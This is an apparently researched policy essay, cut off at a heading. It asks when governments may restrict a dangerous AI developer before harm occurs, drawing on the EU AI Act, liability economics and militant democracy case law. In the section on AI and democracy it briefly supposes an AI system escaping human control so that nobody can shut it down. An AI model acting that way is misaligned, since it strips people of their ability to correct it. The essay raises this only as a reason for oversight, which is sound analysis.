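# When preemptive restriction of a dangerous AI actor is justified before harm occurs

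## What does it mean to restrict an AI actor before harm occurs?

Preemptive restriction is a binding limit that a government places on someone because of harm it expects them to cause, rather than harm they have already caused. Such limits are common in some fields. For example, drug regulators keep untested medicines off the market, and aviation authorities require a special certificate before anyone flies an experimental aircraft. Whether governments should have similar powers over the companies that build the most capable AI models is a newer, unsettled question.

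Suppose a company releases a new AI model. Two weeks later, a regulator's testers report that the model can help an attacker break into the software that hospitals run on, well enough that a small criminal group might shut down several hospitals. No hospital has shut down and no patient has been harmed. The company disputes the finding, saying that the testers used an unrealistic setup and that other models already on the market can do as much. The regulator has to decide this week what to do.

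An AI actor is a company, agency or person that develops, deploys or controls an AI system. The model is part of the system, which the law treats separately from the actor. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs. A "provider" is whoever develops one and puts it on the market, and a "deployer" is whoever uses one under their own authority.

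An order to take one model off the market leaves the company free to train the next, so restricting models that do not exist yet takes a broader order, such as one to stop training. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that regulation should attach mainly to frontier developers, the companies training models at or near the highest current level of capability, because rules based on a model's properties become outdated. SB 1047, a California bill that failed in September 2024, would have covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. That same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below that threshold but beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. This is a good reason to place standing duties, such as reporting, on companies, but not to apply an emergency order to a whole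 company when the evidence concerns one model, as it does in the hospital case.

Preemptive restriction also differs from punishment, which answers a completed offence, and from liability, which requires a party that causes harm to compensate the victims. Both respond to events that a court can examine. The hospital regulator has only a forecast, which can be wrong in two ways. The regulator might suspend a model that would never have closed a hospital, which is a wrongful restriction (a false positive), or hold off on suspending one that then does, which is a missed threat (a false negative).

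The evidentiary threshold is how much proof the law requires before anyone may act, and how serious and near the danger must be. Raising it means fewer wrongful restrictions but more missed threats. The burden of proof decides who loses when the evidence is unclear. If a model's test results are disputed, the model stays on sale when the regulator has the burden, but is withdrawn when the developer has it, until the developer can show that the model is safe.

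### The ladder of restrictions

A regulator usually has options between banning a model and leaving it alone. From mildest to harshest, it can demand information, set conditions on use, delay a release, suspend access, recall a model, halt training, or exclude the company from the field. This sequence combines several separate proposals. The order matters because proportionality requires a measure to be suitable, no harsher than necessary, and not out of balance with its benefit.

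A company that must give a regulator information loses staff time and some secrecy. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists what regulators of frontier models might need, including documents, site inspections, audits and reports of serious accidents. A regulator can withdraw a demand for information at any time, but it cannot undo a leak. In the hospital case, such a demand is the obvious way to find out whether other models can do as much.

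Conditions on use leave the model running with limits. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a guide for companies that need to restrict a model after release, sorts these limits by who may use the model, how often, with which features and for what purpose. The regulator could require a filter on requests about medical software, or reserve the model's security skills for vetted defenders. Such limits are easy to lift, but while in force they hinder honest users, since a hospital's own security staff ask much the same questions as an attacker does.

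When a release is delayed, the developer loses sales and some of its lead, and the public goes without whatever good the model would have done in the meantime. A government can end the delay but cannot recover the lost time. Delay does keep almost every other option open, because nobody outside the company has the model yet, barring theft. This no longer applies to the hospital model, which has already been released.

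Suspending access to a model is harsher because other people have already built applications on it. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown can break those applications, push customers to competitors and, in some industries, lead to loss of life. A regulator should therefore check whether any hospital depends on the model before suspending it. Customers may not come back, even though a developer can restore access quickly. Early suspensions are less disruptive. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its model Galactica after three days, before much depended on either.

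Under the AI Act, a withdrawal stops a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, while a recall takes back or disables what deployers already have. If the developer hosts the model on its own computers, a recall is technically much like a suspension, except that no one has to plan to restore the service. O'Brien and colleagues also describe decommissioning, in which the company destroys the model and its associated data and could restore the model only by training it again.

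A halt to training stops the developer from making its next model. Its chips sit idle, and rivals catch up unless they halt too. The company can usually resume from a saved copy, so its permanent losses are mostly time and perhaps some staff. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, prefers to intervene at this stage because training is easier to police than use, since a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run. But a halt does nothing about a model that already exists. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, argue that once dangerous systems exist, governance has to concentrate on how people run them. In the hospital case, a halt would be far harsher than a filter and would leave the reported danger in place, so it fails the suitability test regardless of how much it burdens the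 developer.

Exclusion removes the company from the field, for instance by revoking its licence. The government can grant the licence again later, but by then the staff, customers and investors will have gone elsewhere, so exclusion is close to permanent. Anderljung and colleagues discuss denying market access as a response to egregious non-compliance and harm, which makes it a penalty for past conduct. Excluding a company because of a forecast alone would need a separate argument, which they do not give.

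EU law already includes some of these measures. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model comply with its duties, mitigate a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may talk to the provider first, and may make commitments the provider offers binding and close the matter. Oddly, a request for mitigation requires an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, while the harsher power to restrict or recall has no such condition of its own, only the general requirement that the request be "necessary and appropriate".

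### Why no one can recall released weights

Most of the ladder depends on the developer still controlling the model. A trained model is a file of numbers, its weights, and anyone with the file and suitable computers can run it. A developer that keeps the file and sells access can monitor, limit or cut off users, update the safeguards, or discontinue the service. Some developers instead publish the weights for anyone to download. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the controls available to a developer that hosts its model and points out that none of them apply to a downloaded copy. Whoever holds the copy can retrain it, remove its safety mechanisms and pass it on without the developer knowing.

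Copies of a model spread quickly. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within a week, Anderljung and colleagues record, users had posted them on several websites in breach of the terms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that once a model's weights are released, there is no way to roll back all existing copies or guarantee that users adopt an update. Barnett rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Even when a model has never left the company, nobody has yet found a way to prove to an outsider that every copy is gone.

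If the hospital model had open weights, a suspension order would bind the company, but the copies would keep running. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that what happens before release therefore matters more. But any evidentiary threshold is harder to meet before release, because users often discover what a model can do only after they get hold of it. Open weights also complicate imminence, the requirement that either the harm or the last chance to prevent it be close in time, because that last chance may come months before any attack.

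A regulator that acts at that point gives up real benefits if it is wrong. *MAIAM* opposes open release for the most dangerous tier of models, but it lists private local use, adaptation to neglected languages, independent auditing and less dependence on a few suppliers as benefits of open weights. Open models also limit what a restriction on a hosted model can achieve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent benchmarks. If the same is true of hacking skills, suspending the hospital model only gives the hospitals some months to repair their software, though that delay could be well worth having.

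### Having a power and using it

People arguing about restriction often conflate whether a government should have a power with whether it should use that power in the case at hand. The answers can differ. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut foreign nationals off from two of its models, the company complied under protest. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent statutory process. But it denied that a narrow way around one model's safeguards was reason enough to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of that, but its position is coherent. A judge could also consistently accept that the hospital model is dangerous and still strike down the order because no statute authorised it.

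The decision to use a power to restrict AI depends on the particular model, test and developer. Creating that power is a separate decision, which depends on how successive officials would use it, including some whom its current supporters would not trust, and on whether a government could build it in time once it was needed. Barnett emphasizes timing most. A government that sees no reason to restrain AI today may want to later, and by then it may not know where the necessary chips are. Nobody can say in advance when the point of no return will come. Barnett therefore recommends tracking chips and requiring developers to report capabilities now, since neither measure halts AI development.

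Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours restraint, but the reasoning does not depend on that view. It supports the ability to see what developers are doing much more strongly than it supports an emergency power, meaning legal authority to act faster, or with fewer prior checks, than ordinary law allows. An official who wants to punish a critic would find a power to switch off a company's main product overnight much more useful than a register of chips.

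### Waiting for harm, and the trouble with not waiting

The alternative to restricting companies early is to let them proceed and make them pay for the harm they cause. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) explains why this often works. Let *x* be what a company spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* the harm. The socially best level of care minimizes *x + p(x)h*. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes regardless of fault, so its own expected cost is also *x + p(x)h*. It therefore chooses the right amount of care without a regulator having to calculate it.

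The result fails when the company cannot pay for the harm it causes. If its assets *A* are smaller than *h*, its expected bill is only *x + p(x)A*, and it spends too little on care, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Suppose an accident would do $500 billion of damage, the company is worth $50 billion, and a $200 million precaution would cut the chance of the accident by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution would save society $500 million on average but save the company only $50 million, so a company that considers only its own costs will skip it. For a rich developer, the problem arises only with very large harms, but those are the harms that prompt talk of preemptive restriction.

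Insurance might close the gap. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes limited, strict liability for catastrophic AI accidents, backed by compulsory insurance, as in nuclear power. Insurers will probably not offer this cover voluntarily. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that policies typically exclude catastrophic risks and concludes that governments would have to mandate the cover. Trout works for an AI insurance company but says the scheme is no substitute for regulation.

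Ability to pay is one of four considerations that Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, uses to choose between liability and regulation. The others are who knows more about the risk, how likely the injurer is to escape a lawsuit, and administrative cost. In the hospital case, knowledge and administrative cost favour waiting, because the developer probably knows its model better than the regulator does and lawsuits cost nothing until harm occurs. The chance of escaping a lawsuit favours restricting the model early, because the attackers might never be found and victims would struggle to prove that the attackers had relied on this model and not another.

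Compensation cannot bring back a patient who has died, and courts are slow. In *The Law of Stop*, a study of how law halts dangerous machines and AI systems, Perez (2026) finds that legal institutions can stop a system once the harm is visible, but do much worse with catastrophic harms that unfold too quickly for a court or agency to build a record.

Still, early action deserves suspicion. The developer of the hospital model has not completed any wrong. The case against it is largely a prediction about what strangers will do with its product, and experts dispute such predictions. Ball and Ramakrishnan call the nature of dangerous model properties "murky and contested", with uncertainty even about how to measure them. Wrongful restrictions are also harder to recognize and correct than missed threats. Everyone can see the hospitals close after a missed threat, but the predicted harm does not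 occur after either a wrongful restriction or a successful one, so a regulator can claim success in both cases.

The developer denying the danger has its own interests, but its accusers may also have something to gain. A competitor profits when the regulator suspends the hospital model, and an official may dislike the company. Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, favour regulating frontier models but concede that regulation can strengthen incumbents and that regulators without enough expertise risk capture by the industry. Militant democracy, the doctrine that a democracy may limit the rights of those who would use them to abolish it, raises similar suspicions because the politicians who want a party banned may also be competing with it for votes.

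## Why might a democracy act against a threat before it does harm?

Karl Loewenstein, a German constitutional lawyer who moved to the United States after the Nazis took power in 1933, coined the term "militant democracy." He published the idea in two articles in the *American Political Science Review* in 1937. He believed that fascism in one form or another already covered more areas and peoples than constitutional government did, and that every remaining democracy had fascist groups of its own.

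### Loewenstein's argument

Loewenstein (1937), in *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I*, argued that fascism was a technique for gaining and holding power, not an ideology. Mussolini had marched on Rome before his movement had a programme, and Franco was fighting a war in Spain without one. Loewenstein needed this claim to answer the objection that laws cannot kill ideas. Germany had outlawed socialist organisations from 1878 to 1890, and the Social Democrats came back once the law was gone. He accepted that the objection held for socialism, but saw no historical evidence that a mere technique could not be resisted once its opponents had recognised it.

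The claim is hard to accept in full. Loewenstein himself listed beliefs that fascist movements shared across Europe, including hatred of communism, antisemitism (less so in Italy) and faith in a single leader. Many people held those beliefs sincerely, and a law against marching in uniform would not change their minds. But his argument can rest on the weaker premise that these movements depended on particular methods and that a government could take those methods away.

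Loewenstein thought fascist methods worked only because democracies tolerated them, and he compared democracy's own machinery to the Trojan horse. A fascist party claimed the same freedom of speech and assembly as any other party and won seats in parliament, where it set about making government unworkable. Meanwhile, the stewards who guarded its meetings grew into a private army. The party carefully stayed within the law until the state was too weak to resist a coup, and the government usually reacted too late because it was afraid of starting a civil war.

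His main evidence was Weimar Germany. In 1922, after the murder of the foreign minister Walther Rathenau, parliament passed a law to protect the republic, but Bavaria defied it and hostile judges weakened it. After the election of September 1930, the government could not pass a constitutional amendment against the extremist parties without those parties' votes. A ban on political uniforms in 1932 lasted less than two months. On this account, the best chance to act had passed well before Hitler became chancellor.

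Loewenstein thought democracies could not match the fascists' emotional appeal, because he believed constitutional government could appeal only to reason. He concluded that democracies had to defend themselves by political and legal means. He compared Europe's position to a state of siege, in which even democratic constitutions let governments suspend rights temporarily, and he wanted governments to rescue democracy "even at the risk and cost of violating fundamental principles".

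*Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, II* (1937) sorts the laws that European democracies had already passed or proposed into fourteen groups. The most sweeping laws banned subversive movements outright. Many countries outlawed party uniforms, private armies and unauthorised military training, and tightened their gun laws. Some made it an offence to incite hatred of a religious or political group, insult republican institutions, spread false rumours or praise political criminals. Governments also limited the political activity of civil servants, tried to keep propaganda out of the barracks, and set up political police. Czechoslovakia went furthest, with a 1933 law that let its government dissolve any party whose activity it considered likely to endanger the state. Membership alone was enough to prove guilt, although the Supreme Administrative Tribunal had the final say on whether a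 dissolution was legal.

Loewenstein concluded that fascism had not got out of control in any democracy that adopted such laws. The evidence for this is mixed. Nazi parties had never won a seat in the national parliaments of Sweden, Norway or Denmark, so the laws there may have had little to stop. In Czechoslovakia, German nationalists regrouped under a new name after their ban and won 44 seats in 1935. Finland supports his conclusion better. After suppressing the Communists, its government used the same powers against the Lapua movement, a nationalist force that attempted an armed uprising. It later banned private armies and party uniforms. A fascist party could still stand for election, but without these it became one of several minor parties.

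Loewenstein was badly wrong about Estonia, where Konstantin Päts used emergency powers against a movement modelled on the Nazis and then ruled through a single party. Loewenstein expected this to be temporary and presented it as a way of preserving democracy by undemocratic methods. Päts had not restored free competition between parties when the Soviet Union occupied the country in 1940. Loewenstein condemned Engelbert Dollfuss, the Austrian chancellor, for crushing a socialist party that was loyal to the constitution, but he offered no way to distinguish a leader like Dollfuss from a trustworthy one in advance.

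Loewenstein relied on the character of those in power, calling for "disciplined authority, by liberal-minded men" until society had adjusted to the technological age. Wordliczek (2026), in *Can AI Save Democracy?*, considers it naive to expect such men to give up power when their work is done, and judges this remedy no better than the problem it was meant to solve. Croce (2024), in *Democracy constrained or militant*, compares Loewenstein with Carl Schmitt, a jurist who joined the Nazi party, and concludes that each held a form of conservatism that can damage democracy.

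### How Germany wrote the idea into its constitution

Loewenstein had argued for a temporary emergency measure. West Germany's founders made it permanent and gave judges much of the power to apply it. Article 9 of the *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* (1949) prohibits associations that break the criminal law or oppose the constitutional order. Under Article 18, individuals who abuse freedoms such as speech, assembly or property to fight the "free democratic basic order" (roughly, human rights, the rule of law and competitive elections) forfeit those freedoms if the Federal Constitutional Court so rules. As of 2022, the court had never ordered a forfeiture.

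Article 21 makes a party unconstitutional if its aims or its supporters' behaviour show that it seeks to undermine or abolish the basic order, or to endanger the country's existence. A later amendment added the milder step of cutting off the party's public funding. The Constitutional Court decides in both cases.

Germany's Basic Law treats parties differently from other associations. According to the Federal Ministry of the Interior's *Banning political parties*, a federal or state interior minister can ban an association by order, but only the Federal Constitutional Court can ban a party. Only the federal government or either house of parliament can request a party ban, except that a state government can do so if the party operates only in that state. The ministry explains that majority parties could otherwise use bans to get rid of competitors. The court has banned two parties, a successor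 to the Nazi party in 1952 and the Communists in 1956, and it now requires some evidence that a party could achieve its aims.

The political theorist Schupmann describes militant democracy as three connected devices: limits on political rights, parts of the constitution that nobody may amend, and a constitutional court with final authority. On this view, a party ban is only one of several barriers. Even if a hostile party won a large majority, the unamendable clauses would deny it a legal way to abolish democracy, as long as officials and judges kept obeying the constitution.

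### Four later justifications

A ban isn't fair to its targets just because a constitution authorises it. Loewenstein had mostly argued that democracies must restrict their opponents to survive. Later writers tried to explain why doing so doesn't wrong those opponents.

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in a note to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that if a society tolerates everyone without limit, the intolerant will destroy it, and tolerance with it. He claimed a right to suppress intolerant opinions, by force if necessary, once their followers refused to argue and answered with fists or pistols. He did not want to suppress them as long as argument and public opinion could keep them in check. This trigger is fairly clear, but it would come late in the case that worried Loewenstein, where a party obeys the law until it is strong enough to break it. Popper also did not say who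 should decide when to act.

John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that an intolerant group cannot complain if others do not tolerate it, because people can complain only about breaches of principles they accept themselves. But he did not think this alone entitles the tolerant to suppress the group. They may restrict it only when they sincerely and reasonably believe that their own security and the institutions of liberty are in danger. A stable society can usually wait, and living under free institutions may persuade the intolerant to accept them. Rawls added that any forecast of damage to public order must rest on evidence and reasoning that everyone can accept. This condition is hard to meet when acting early, because early action usually relies on disputed forecasts.

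Alexander Kirshner, a political scientist at Duke University, argues in *A Theory of Militant Democracy* (2014) that everyone has a right to participate in democracy, including people who would deny that right to others. Duke Today's *New Book Looks at Political Ethics of Undemocratic Groups and Democracy* (2013) explains that under his "self-limiting" theory, a government may exclude a group when its participation threatens other people's rights or puts representative government at risk. Because the excluded group still has a right to participate, exclusion involves a moral loss even when it is justified. The government therefore has to keep exclusion as narrow as possible and should want the group to take part again.

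Kirshner's theory explains what a restricted party is still owed, which Loewenstein hardly discussed. It also covers groups with very different aims, from the far-right British National Party to the Democratic Party in the American South after the Civil War. It is less helpful for deciding when to act. Southern Democrats were already keeping Black citizens from voting, so officials could point to rights the party had violated. A party that has only promised to violate rights is a harder case, and Kirshner devotes a separate chapter to preventive intervention.

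In *Militant Democracy* (2018), the Dutch legal philosopher Bastiaan Rijpkema explains why timing matters. Building on the work of George van den Bergh, a Dutch lawyer of the 1930s, he understands democracy as self-correction, in which voters can reverse their mistakes at the next election. A decision to abolish elections is different because it removes the means of reversing it. The Loop's *Democratising militant democracy?* describes this theory as minimalist. Society defends the regular elections, rival parties and free speech needed to make reversible decisions, and leaves everything else open to politics. A party may campaign to nationalise every bank or close every border, since a later parliament could undo either.

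This supports acting early because one of the two possible errors is harder to correct. A court can lift a ban on a harmless party, but if it spares a party that then abolishes elections, there may be no court left to correct the mistake. The argument is much weaker for a long series of bans than for a single one, because a government that keeps banning its rivals also ends self-correction. Rijpkema's standard therefore has to apply to the defenders of democracy as well as to those they accuse.

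### The case against

Hans Kelsen, an Austrian jurist who helped write his country's 1920 constitution, argued in 1932, with the Nazis close to power, that a democracy should refuse to save itself in this way. He reasoned that if a majority wants to end democracy, anyone who stops it by force is already ruling against the people. Simon's *Old Ghosts in the Age of AI* quotes the best-known line of Kelsen's argument: "One must remain faithful to one's flag even when the ship is sinking." Lars Vinx's *Democratic equality and militant democracy* sets out the related objection that restricting some citizens' political rights breaches the political equality on which democracy rests.

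On Rijpkema's account, today's majority is only part of the people over time. Voters who abolish elections bind later majorities, including those among themselves who change their minds, and equality gives them no right to do that. This argument holds if democracy is a continuing arrangement among equals, which no single vote can rightly end. If democracy is only a way of counting votes, Kelsen is right that the last vote counts like any other.

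Kelsen's point still has some practical force either way. Banning a small party is easy but seldom necessary, while a party large enough to be dangerous may have so many supporters that a ban would provoke the crisis it was meant to prevent. Militant democrats need to act between those two stages, and it is hard to tell at the time when that is.

In *What's Wrong with Militant Democracy?* (2017), Carlo Invernizzi Accetti and Ian Zuckerman argue that a democracy has no fully democratic way to decide whom to exclude as an enemy, because that decision settles who may take part in democratic decisions. They think the decision is bound to be arbitrary, and that a state that gets used to making it becomes more open to authoritarian abuse. They conclude that a democracy has to live with some political risk.

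The German arrangement reduces this problem but does not remove it. The constitution sets the test in advance, politicians can only apply for a ban, and judges who do not stand for election decide. Someone still has to interpret words like "undermine". Kirshner's theory goes a little further by focusing on what a group threatens to do to other people's rights. That is at least a question about evidence, whereas calling someone an enemy is closer to judging who they are. All laws are vague in places, and courts still manage to apply them. The objection is most serious where the executive both names the enemy and imposes the penalty, as the Czechoslovak government could until a court reviewed its decision.

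Militant democracy has also been criticised for distrusting ordinary people. In *Three Models of Democratic Self-Defence*, Anthoula Malkopoulou and Ludvig Norman accuse it of an elitism that excludes citizens, and Loewenstein's writing offers ample evidence for this, including his view that liberal democracy suited only "the political aristocrats among the nations". Malkopoulou and Norman compare it with a procedural model, which lets everyone take part in politics but which they find too detached from social conditions, and with a social model, which they prefer. The social model treats extremism partly as a result of deprivation, so it aims to include more people through social policy. In *Theories of democratic self-defence*, Malkopoulou (2022) adds that theorists have neglected toleration, even though democracies use it more often than exclusion.

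Loewenstein had considered economic explanations and doubted them. He wrote that Belgium had little acute poverty in 1936, yet the fascist Rexists won more than ten per cent of the vote there. One country cannot settle the matter, but even if Malkopoulou and Norman are right about the causes, social policy takes years to work, and the Weimar government in 1930 did not have that long. A government can use both social policy and early restrictions, and it is more likely to need the restrictions if it has neglected social policy.

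### How far the argument carries to an AI developer

None of these theorists was writing about companies that train AI models, so their arguments apply to a frontier developer only by analogy. Simon comes closest, arguing that AI can disrupt how citizens inform themselves and make decisions, and that this threat to democracy parallels the totalitarian movements of the last century. But Simon is mainly concerned with governments that use AI to watch and control their citizens, and gives no test for restricting a developer. Wordliczek instead considers AI as a means of repairing democracy.

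Rijpkema's argument is the one that best applies to AI. If a small group used an AI system to seize and hold a government, or if a system escaped human control and nobody could shut it down, people would lose the ability to reverse the decision that had led there, just as they would if a party abolished elections. If a developer were about to create a system that made either outcome possible, a democracy would have the same reason to act early as it has against a party that intends to abolish elections.

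Militant democracy adds a reason for early action only where the predicted harm would take away the public's power to correct its mistakes. Most AI harms, however serious, would not do that. If criminals used the model in the hospital example to close several hospitals, patients might die, but the country would still hold elections and its parliament could tighten the law the next month. The case for suspending that model therefore has to rest on ordinary safety grounds. Irreversibility alone is not enough either, because publishing the weights of a harmless model is also irreversible and does not endanger democracy.

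Another similarity is that the chance to act can pass. The Weimar government could have amended the constitution against the extremist parties before September 1930 but not afterwards. Barnett's case for tracking chips now also relies on a limited opportunity to act. There could be a closer parallel if a government came to depend so heavily on one developer that it could no longer act against that company without its cooperation. But Loewenstein identified Germany's missed opportunity in hindsight. Anyone who wants a restriction can say that this is the last chance, and the claim is hard to disprove at the time.

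The analogy with party bans is weaker when it comes to what the accused has done. Under the Basic Law, courts judge parties by their aims and their adherents' behaviour, and parties need publicity, so a court can read their speeches and programmes. A frontier developer usually says that it wants its models to be safe, and may well mean it. The case against it concerns what a model can do and how carefully the company handles it. Rawls could say that an intolerant sect has no standing to complain, because it rejects the principle it appeals to. A careless developer has not rejected that principle, so it keeps its full standing to complain. This seems to strengthen its claim to a hearing, and perhaps to compensation if the forecast turns out to be wrong.

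Restricting an AI company usually affects rights less central to democracy than banning a political party does. A party ban takes away supporters' chosen way of competing for power, while suspending a model deprives a company of revenue and its customers of a service. Germany's Basic Law reflects this difference. Article 12 allows ordinary legislation to regulate how people practise an occupation, but only the Constitutional Court can ban a party. That protection exists to stop ruling parties from banning their rivals, a concern that does not normally apply to a company, which is not running for office. An AI developer looks more like an association under Article 9, which a minister may ban first and a court may review afterwards. That would justify a faster procedure than a party ban requires, and probably a lower evidentiary threshold for mild and temporary measures.

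Restrictions on speech are the exception. Article 5 protects research as well as opinion, and an order that stops a developer from publishing its findings restricts both. Many people also use AI models to write and look things up, so a government that could switch off a model because of its answers on politics would have a power close to censorship. A developer may also be a public critic of the government. In these cases, the suspicion that protects political parties applies too, and the case for having a judge decide first is much stronger.

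Requiring restrictions to apply generally partly protects critics from being singled out. According to Loewenstein's survey, the Swiss government proposed a public order law in 1936 that named only the Communist Party, and the public reacted so strongly that parliament began turning it into a general ban on subversive movements. Article 19 of Germany's Basic Law also says that a law restricting a basic right must apply generally and not merely to a single case. For AI, the equivalent is to define the dangerous capability in legislation before anyone knows which developer will reach it first. Officials could still write the definition with one company in mind, but they would have to apply it to that company's competitors too.

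A model can also be dangerous when its owner means no harm. Thieves might steal it, customers might misuse it, or it might act in ways its developer neither intended nor noticed. A political party's danger, by contrast, comes from what its leaders and members do. The AI case is easier in one respect, because a regulator can restrict a model without declaring anyone an enemy of democracy. Much of Invernizzi Accetti and Zuckerman's objection therefore does not apply.

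The parts of Loewenstein's list most useful for AI are therefore those that dealt with means. Finland took away the fascists' private army and uniforms but let them keep their party. The equivalent for the hospital model is a filter on its hacking skills. Malkopoulou and Norman's approach is to make society less vulnerable, which here means repairing the hospitals' software while the filter is in force.

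Deciding how much capability is too much is still somewhat arbitrary. Few voters or judges can assess a test of hacking skills, so the decision tends to pass to specialists. Jan-Werner Müller's *Citizens as Militant Democrats* discusses the charge that militant democracy resembles technocracy, or rule by experts, because it is imposed from above. The charge is at least as serious for AI regulation. Rawls's requirement of evidence that everyone can accept suggests a partial remedy. The regulator could publish its tests and let the developer and outside researchers repeat them, though it may have to withhold details that would help an attacker.

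Finally, the state itself may be the dangerous AI actor. Loewenstein assumed that the government was defending democracy against somebody else, and Estonia showed how much depended on that assumption. Simon points out that the likely regulators of AI surveillance tools also have free access to them, and recalls that Canada's prime minister ordered banks to freeze accounts linked to protesting truckers without a court order. Suppose an intelligence agency wanted the hospital model's hacking skills. Ordering the company to suspend the model would take it away from the public, but the agency might keep a copy. Militant democracy gives no reason to exempt the agency, since officials can also abolish elections and are better placed to do so than most companies. A restriction on a capability that threatens democratic control should bind both public and private bodies, and someone outside the executive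 needs the power to enforce it.

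## How much danger have courts required before a party is banned?

Theorists of militant democracy have mostly explained why a state may act early. They have said much less about how near or how likely the danger must be, which judges have to decide when a party comes before them. German judges first held that a party's chance of success did not matter, but changed their minds sixty-one years later. The European Court of Human Rights requires the risk to be fairly close. The US Supreme Court now requires it to be immediate, though its cases concern speakers, not party bans.

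### Two bans without a forecast

Former Nazis founded the Socialist Reich Party in 1949. In May 1951 it won 11 per cent of the vote in Lower Saxony, and that November the federal government asked Germany's new Federal Constitutional Court to ban it. The constitution protects the "free democratic basic order" without defining it, so the judges first had to define it themselves. They included human rights, the separation of powers, a government answerable to parliament, independent courts, and several parties with equal chances. The party's programme was vague enough to look harmless, so the judges relied instead on who ran the party, how tightly its leaders controlled it and how its followers behaved. They concluded that it was the Nazi party's successor, and in October 1952 they dissolved it and took away its seats. Their test did not depend on whether the party could ever have come to power.

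The Communist Party was a harder case because it was plainly in decline. It fell to 2.2 per cent in the 1953 federal election and lost all its seats while the court was still considering the government's application. When the judges banned it in August 1956, they added a requirement that a party take an actively combative, aggressive attitude towards the existing order before it could be banned, since rejecting the constitution's principles was not enough. They found that attitude in the Communists' commitment to revolution and the dictatorship of the proletariat. But they also held that a party could be unconstitutional even if it had no prospect of achieving its aims in the foreseeable future.

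This approach has some merit, because a court that looks only at aims and conduct can rely on existing speeches, resolutions and training manuals and doesn't have to predict an election. But it makes the ban very hard to defend as prevention. If the Communists could not have overthrown the republic, banning them prevented little, while their remaining supporters lost their chosen way of taking part in politics. Kirshner's theory, which allows exclusion only to protect other people's rights or representative government, would probably rule out such a ban.

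### The case that informants ruined

In 2001 the federal government and both houses of parliament applied to ban the National Democratic Party (NPD), a far-right party founded in 1964. The court stopped the case in March 2003 without deciding whether the party was dangerous. Theil (2017), in *A Vote of Confidence for the German Democratic Order*, attributes the failure mainly to the domestic intelligence services' informants in the party's upper ranks. Some statements in the applications came from people who had worked for the state. Three of the seven judges thought this made a fair case impossible. The other four wanted to continue, but a decision against a party needs a two-thirds majority of the court's eight-member panel, so three judges were enough to end the case.

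The state's informants had helped to lead the party, so nobody could be sure how far its statements were its own. They might also have told the government how the party planned to defend itself. When the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the state governments, applied again in 2013, it had to show that both problems were gone. The Federal Constitutional Court's *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017), its summary of the judgment, records that the agencies had deactivated every informant at executive level by the time the Bundesrat announced its plan to apply. The judges were also satisfied that nobody had used intelligence methods to spy on the party's legal strategy.

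### Potentiality

In January 2017, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court unanimously refused to ban the NPD because nothing suggested that the party would achieve its aims. The judges found that it was working systematically to replace the constitutional order with an authoritarian state for an ethnically defined "people's community". The party would have deprived foreigners, migrants and religious minorities of most of their rights, and its ideas resembled those of the Nazis.

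Under the potentiality test, a party can be banned only if it actively pursues unconstitutional aims, rather than merely holding them, and there are "specific and weighty indications" that it could succeed. The judges openly dropped the contrary rule from the Communist case. *Germany's New Militant Democracy Regime* (Molier and Rijpkema, 2018) therefore treats potentiality as part of a new regime for party bans.

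The Federal Constitutional Court considered whether the NPD might have achieved its aims through democratic politics or through intimidation. The party seemed unable to succeed democratically. In more than fifty years it had never kept a lasting place in a state parliament. It had fewer than 6,000 members and a single seat in the European Parliament, its organisation was shrinking, and no party in the federal or state parliaments would form a coalition with it. On intimidation, the court accepted that party members sometimes frightened people, but found that the party dominated only the tiny village of Jamel. The court left threats and violence to the police and the criminal courts.

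A party with a modest but real chance of entering government might well satisfy the test, which does not require a specific danger, let alone a probable or imminent one. The judges called the NPD's success by democratic means "entirely impossible", which leaves open how much possibility would be enough. The test also makes the timing problem from Kelsen's argument part of the law, because a court must now leave a hostile party alone while it is weak.

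The Federal Constitutional Court held that proportionality plays no part in German ban proceedings, so it cannot spare a party that meets every condition for a ban on the ground that dissolution would be too harsh. The outcome therefore depends heavily on where the threshold is set. In its *Headnotes to the Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017*, the court called a ban the sharpest weapon a democracy has against an organised enemy, "albeit a double-edged one".

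Within months parliament passed the amendment that lets the court cut off a party's public funding. The court first used this power in January 2024, when it excluded the same party, by then renamed Die Heimat (The Homeland), from funding for six years. To lose funding, a party must have aims and conduct directed against the basic order, but it needs no prospect of success. The court could therefore cut off funding on grounds it had found insufficient for a ban in 2017. The party had so few voters by 2024 that it had little public money to lose, though it also lost tax advantages. The case is more useful for its principle that a lighter restriction can have a lower threshold.

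### Refah and the risk that is close enough

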